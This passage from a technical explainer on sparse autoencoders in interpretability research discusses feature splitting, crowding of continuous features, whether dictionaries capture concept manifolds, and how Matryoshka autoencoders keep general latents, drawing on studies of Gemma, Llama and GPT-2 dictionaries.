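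One continuous feature may be enough to cause this. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature continuous and all the others discrete. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Since each discrete feature needs only one latent, the other 97 million latents all divided up the continuous feature.

### Does this happen in real dictionaries?

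The paper leaves this open because nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It estimates $\alpha$ by ranking the latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire. Between the 100th and 10,000th latents, frequency fell with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57, which the paper interprets as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in its formula is $1+\alpha$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which the model doesn't allow. The paper also points out that latent frequencies may not match feature frequencies, because absorption, composite latents and tiling would all distort them. A second estimate, which the paper calls highly speculative, uses the rate at which language models improve with size and gives an $\alpha$ of 0.07 or 0.34.

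The value of $\beta$ depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05. That is below every positive estimate of $\alpha$, so features of this shape could cause severe crowding.

The result changed when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be present more or less strongly. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. This is likely because the encoder's threshold is fixed. Suppose a latent fires when the activation along its direction exceeds 0.87. At a distance of 1, it fires within 30 degrees of that direction. At a distance of 2, it fires within 64 degrees, and at 0.5 it never fires. The latent therefore can't cover the same narrow tile at every strength. Michaud and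 colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case and say this result is probably the strongest argument against severe crowding.

They also looked for tiles directly. When 24 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Some Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B contain 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour more similar than that. In the one dictionary they investigated, which has about 262,000 latents, all of these neighbours were dead. So the Gemma Scope dictionaries don't seem to contain large numbers of very fine tiles. The test would miss coarser tiling, since neighbours among seven evenly spaced latents have a similarity of only 0.62.

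### Whether autoencoders capture manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a continuous feature:

| Name | Which latents fire | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | the same small group at every point | latents whose changing strengths together give the position |
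| Shattering | different latents in different regions | narrow latents that seldom fire together |
| Dilution | many overlapping latents at each point | partly redundant latents, with no small group that is sufficient |

Shattering is the closest of the three to the clean splits in the early reports.

In the first experiment, autoencoders were trained on artificial 128-dimensional data containing 48 known manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when about four latents could fire at once. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with many more, they were diluted. Every dictionary had 512 latents, so the sparsity setting alone can produce a family of narrow latents.

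For a real model, Bhalla and colleagues used the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of autoencoder, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions and 64, 128 or 256 latents active at a time. They analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained variance levelled off only after they had added far more latents than the manifold had dimensions, so the dictionaries did not capture the manifolds compactly. Bhalla and colleagues classify the result as dilution, although many individual latents responded to limited regions of the manifolds.

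These manifolds also affect Llama's output. When the researchers moved its activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly. This is evidence of a continuous representation that doesn't depend on a dictionary.

The latents for years fit neither simple picture. Most of the autoencoders had latents that fire on years with the same last digit, and others that carry information about the decade. Ten latents of each kind would be enough to identify every year in a century, whereas one latent per year would take a hundred. A latent for years ending in 7 is neither a child of a latent for the 1980s nor a tile covering neighbouring years.

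Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant latents for each of colours, days and temperature, and tried to recover the three groups. Decoder similarity failed to separate them clearly, but measures based on which latents fire together succeeded. Although the test involved only nine latents, it supports the earlier concern that maps based on decoder similarity can miss members of a family.

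The study shows that Llama has continuous features and that autoencoders break them up, which makes endless splitting plausible for some concepts. It doesn't follow tiles from one dictionary size to the next, however. The findings also apply less to base64, where the split between letters and digits has a discrete cause.

### When the number of latents levels off

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. Its experiment used logic problems known as sparse parity, in which the task is to determine whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd or even. The number of features levelled off in larger dictionaries when the L1 coefficient was at least 0.1, but not when it was 0.01. A coefficient of 10 was so strong that it suppressed features altogether.

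The paper doesn't simply count live latents. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten equally active latents give $F = 10$. If one of them splits into four equal children, the dictionary has 13 latents, but $F$ rises only to 11.5. If a latent with 0.1% of the activation splits into ten, $F$ rises by about 0.2%. So if $F$ levels off, the most active latents have stopped splitting, but rare ones could still be splitting.

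The experiment is good evidence that splitting can stop, and that a weak penalty can produce spurious splitting in a network with few features. The researchers could recognise that a penalty of 0.01 was too weak because they knew roughly how simple the networks' task was. The lesson is harder to apply to language models such as Claude or GPT-2, because nobody has an independent limit on the number of features in them. A flat curve for these models might mean either that the penalty is right or that it is strong enough to hide finer features.

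### When an optimal dictionary stops splitting

Dorrell shows why the penalty matters. Suppose a dictionary leaves an error of length $e$ on some activation vector. A new latent that points along this error and fires at a small strength $a$ changes the loss on that vector by

$$-2ae + a^2 + \lambda a$$

This can be negative only if $e$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. (Dorrell writes the penalty with an extra factor of 2, so the threshold in the paper is $\lambda$.) If a dictionary is at a local minimum of the loss and every error is below the threshold, no larger dictionary can achieve a lower loss.

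In the earlier example with the activation vectors (12, 5) and (12, −5), $\lambda$ was 2, so the threshold was 1. A single latent left an error of length 5.1 on each vector, so splitting it was worthwhile. The two children each left an error of exactly 1, so there was nothing to gain from a third. With a lower penalty, smaller differences between activation vectors are enough to justify another latent, which may partly explain the continued growth in the sparse-parity experiment.

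Where splitting stops also depends on the number of distinct directions in the data, measured from the bias $\mathbf{b}_d$. Vectors that differ only in length can share a latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four were active, one for each arm.

An unlimited dictionary would have an ideal solution, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, but its latents would represent directions in the data, which needn't be the model's features. Suppose a model has ten features that are either on or off, occur in every combination and point in independent directions. Its nonzero activations then have 1,023 possible directions, one for each combination of active features. With a small enough sparsity penalty, the ideal dictionary has a latent for each of them. If the features also vary in strength independently, every ratio of strengths gives a new direction,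 so splitting can continue without limit even though the model has only ten features and no curved manifolds.

Dorrell's rule that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another is active also explains why a parent tends to disappear or develop gaps. A latent for labradors beside one for all dogs would break the rule. Splitting avoids this by giving each breed its own latent, so that no two overlap. Absorption also avoids the overlap, but the old latent keeps firing for dogs that have no latent of their own. On this view, absorption is a kind of splitting in which one child covers the dogs that the other children don't.

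To test this, Dorrell took about 3,700 frequently active latents from a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and checked all 14 million ordered pairs. On text like the training data, no pair broke the theory's condition, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words fires so widely on French text that it is active whenever a latent for words like "as" is. Whether one latent is the parent of another can therefore depend on the text used to compare them.

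A dictionary can pass the test without being optimal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The weekday latents in another GPT-2 dictionary would be an exception to the theory if the three general ones still fire fully on every day alongside the specific ones.

### Keeping coarse and fine latents together

If ordinary training tends to remove general latents, researchers can change the loss so that it needs them. Bussmann and colleagues do this with Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as do the first $m_2$, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The reconstruction part of the loss becomes

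$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m_k}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m_k}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_k$ latents. The early latents have to be useful without the later ones, which favours general concepts. The later latents can then add detail.

In the earlier example of absorption, "starts with S" was (1, 0) and the word "short" was (1, 1), and an ordinary autoencoder reduced its sparsity penalty by $0.59\lambda$ by keeping the S latent off on "short". Now suppose the S latent comes first and also has to reconstruct each word without the later latents. The squared error on "short" is then 1 if the S latent fires and 2 if it stays off. This extra error outweighs the reduction in the penalty unless $\lambda$ is above about 1.7. The S latent could also reduce its error by tilting towards "short", so nesting doesn't guarantee that it represents only "starts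 with S".

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known features. They arranged the features in a tree, where a child could be present only if its parent was, and gave both kinds of autoencoder exactly as many latents as there were features. In the ordinary autoencoder, the parent latent switched off when one of its children fired, and the parent and child decoder vectors became similar. The nested autoencoder recovered nearly the right directions, and its parent latents stayed active when their children fired.

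Both autoencoders were trained on the same data and had enough latents, so the gaps in the ordinary dictionary came from its training objective. This supports the earlier point that a missing general latent doesn't mean the language model lacks the general feature. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a dictionary may have latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, while each of the narrower latents still carries the shared punctuation direction.

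Ordinary dictionaries also often became worse at practical tasks as they grew, while nested ones often kept their performance or improved, though they were slightly worse at reconstruction. This weakens the 2023 suggestion that dictionary size matters little. A small ordinary dictionary may still be a useful summary, but a large one doesn't necessarily contain the same summary with more detail added.

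Nested dictionaries are also biased, because their loss rewards general latents whether or not the language model uses the corresponding concepts, and researchers choose where the cut-offs fall. The artificial data had a real hierarchy, but to test whether a language model uses a general concept, one would still have to intervene on its latent and check that the model's predictions change as the latent's label suggests.
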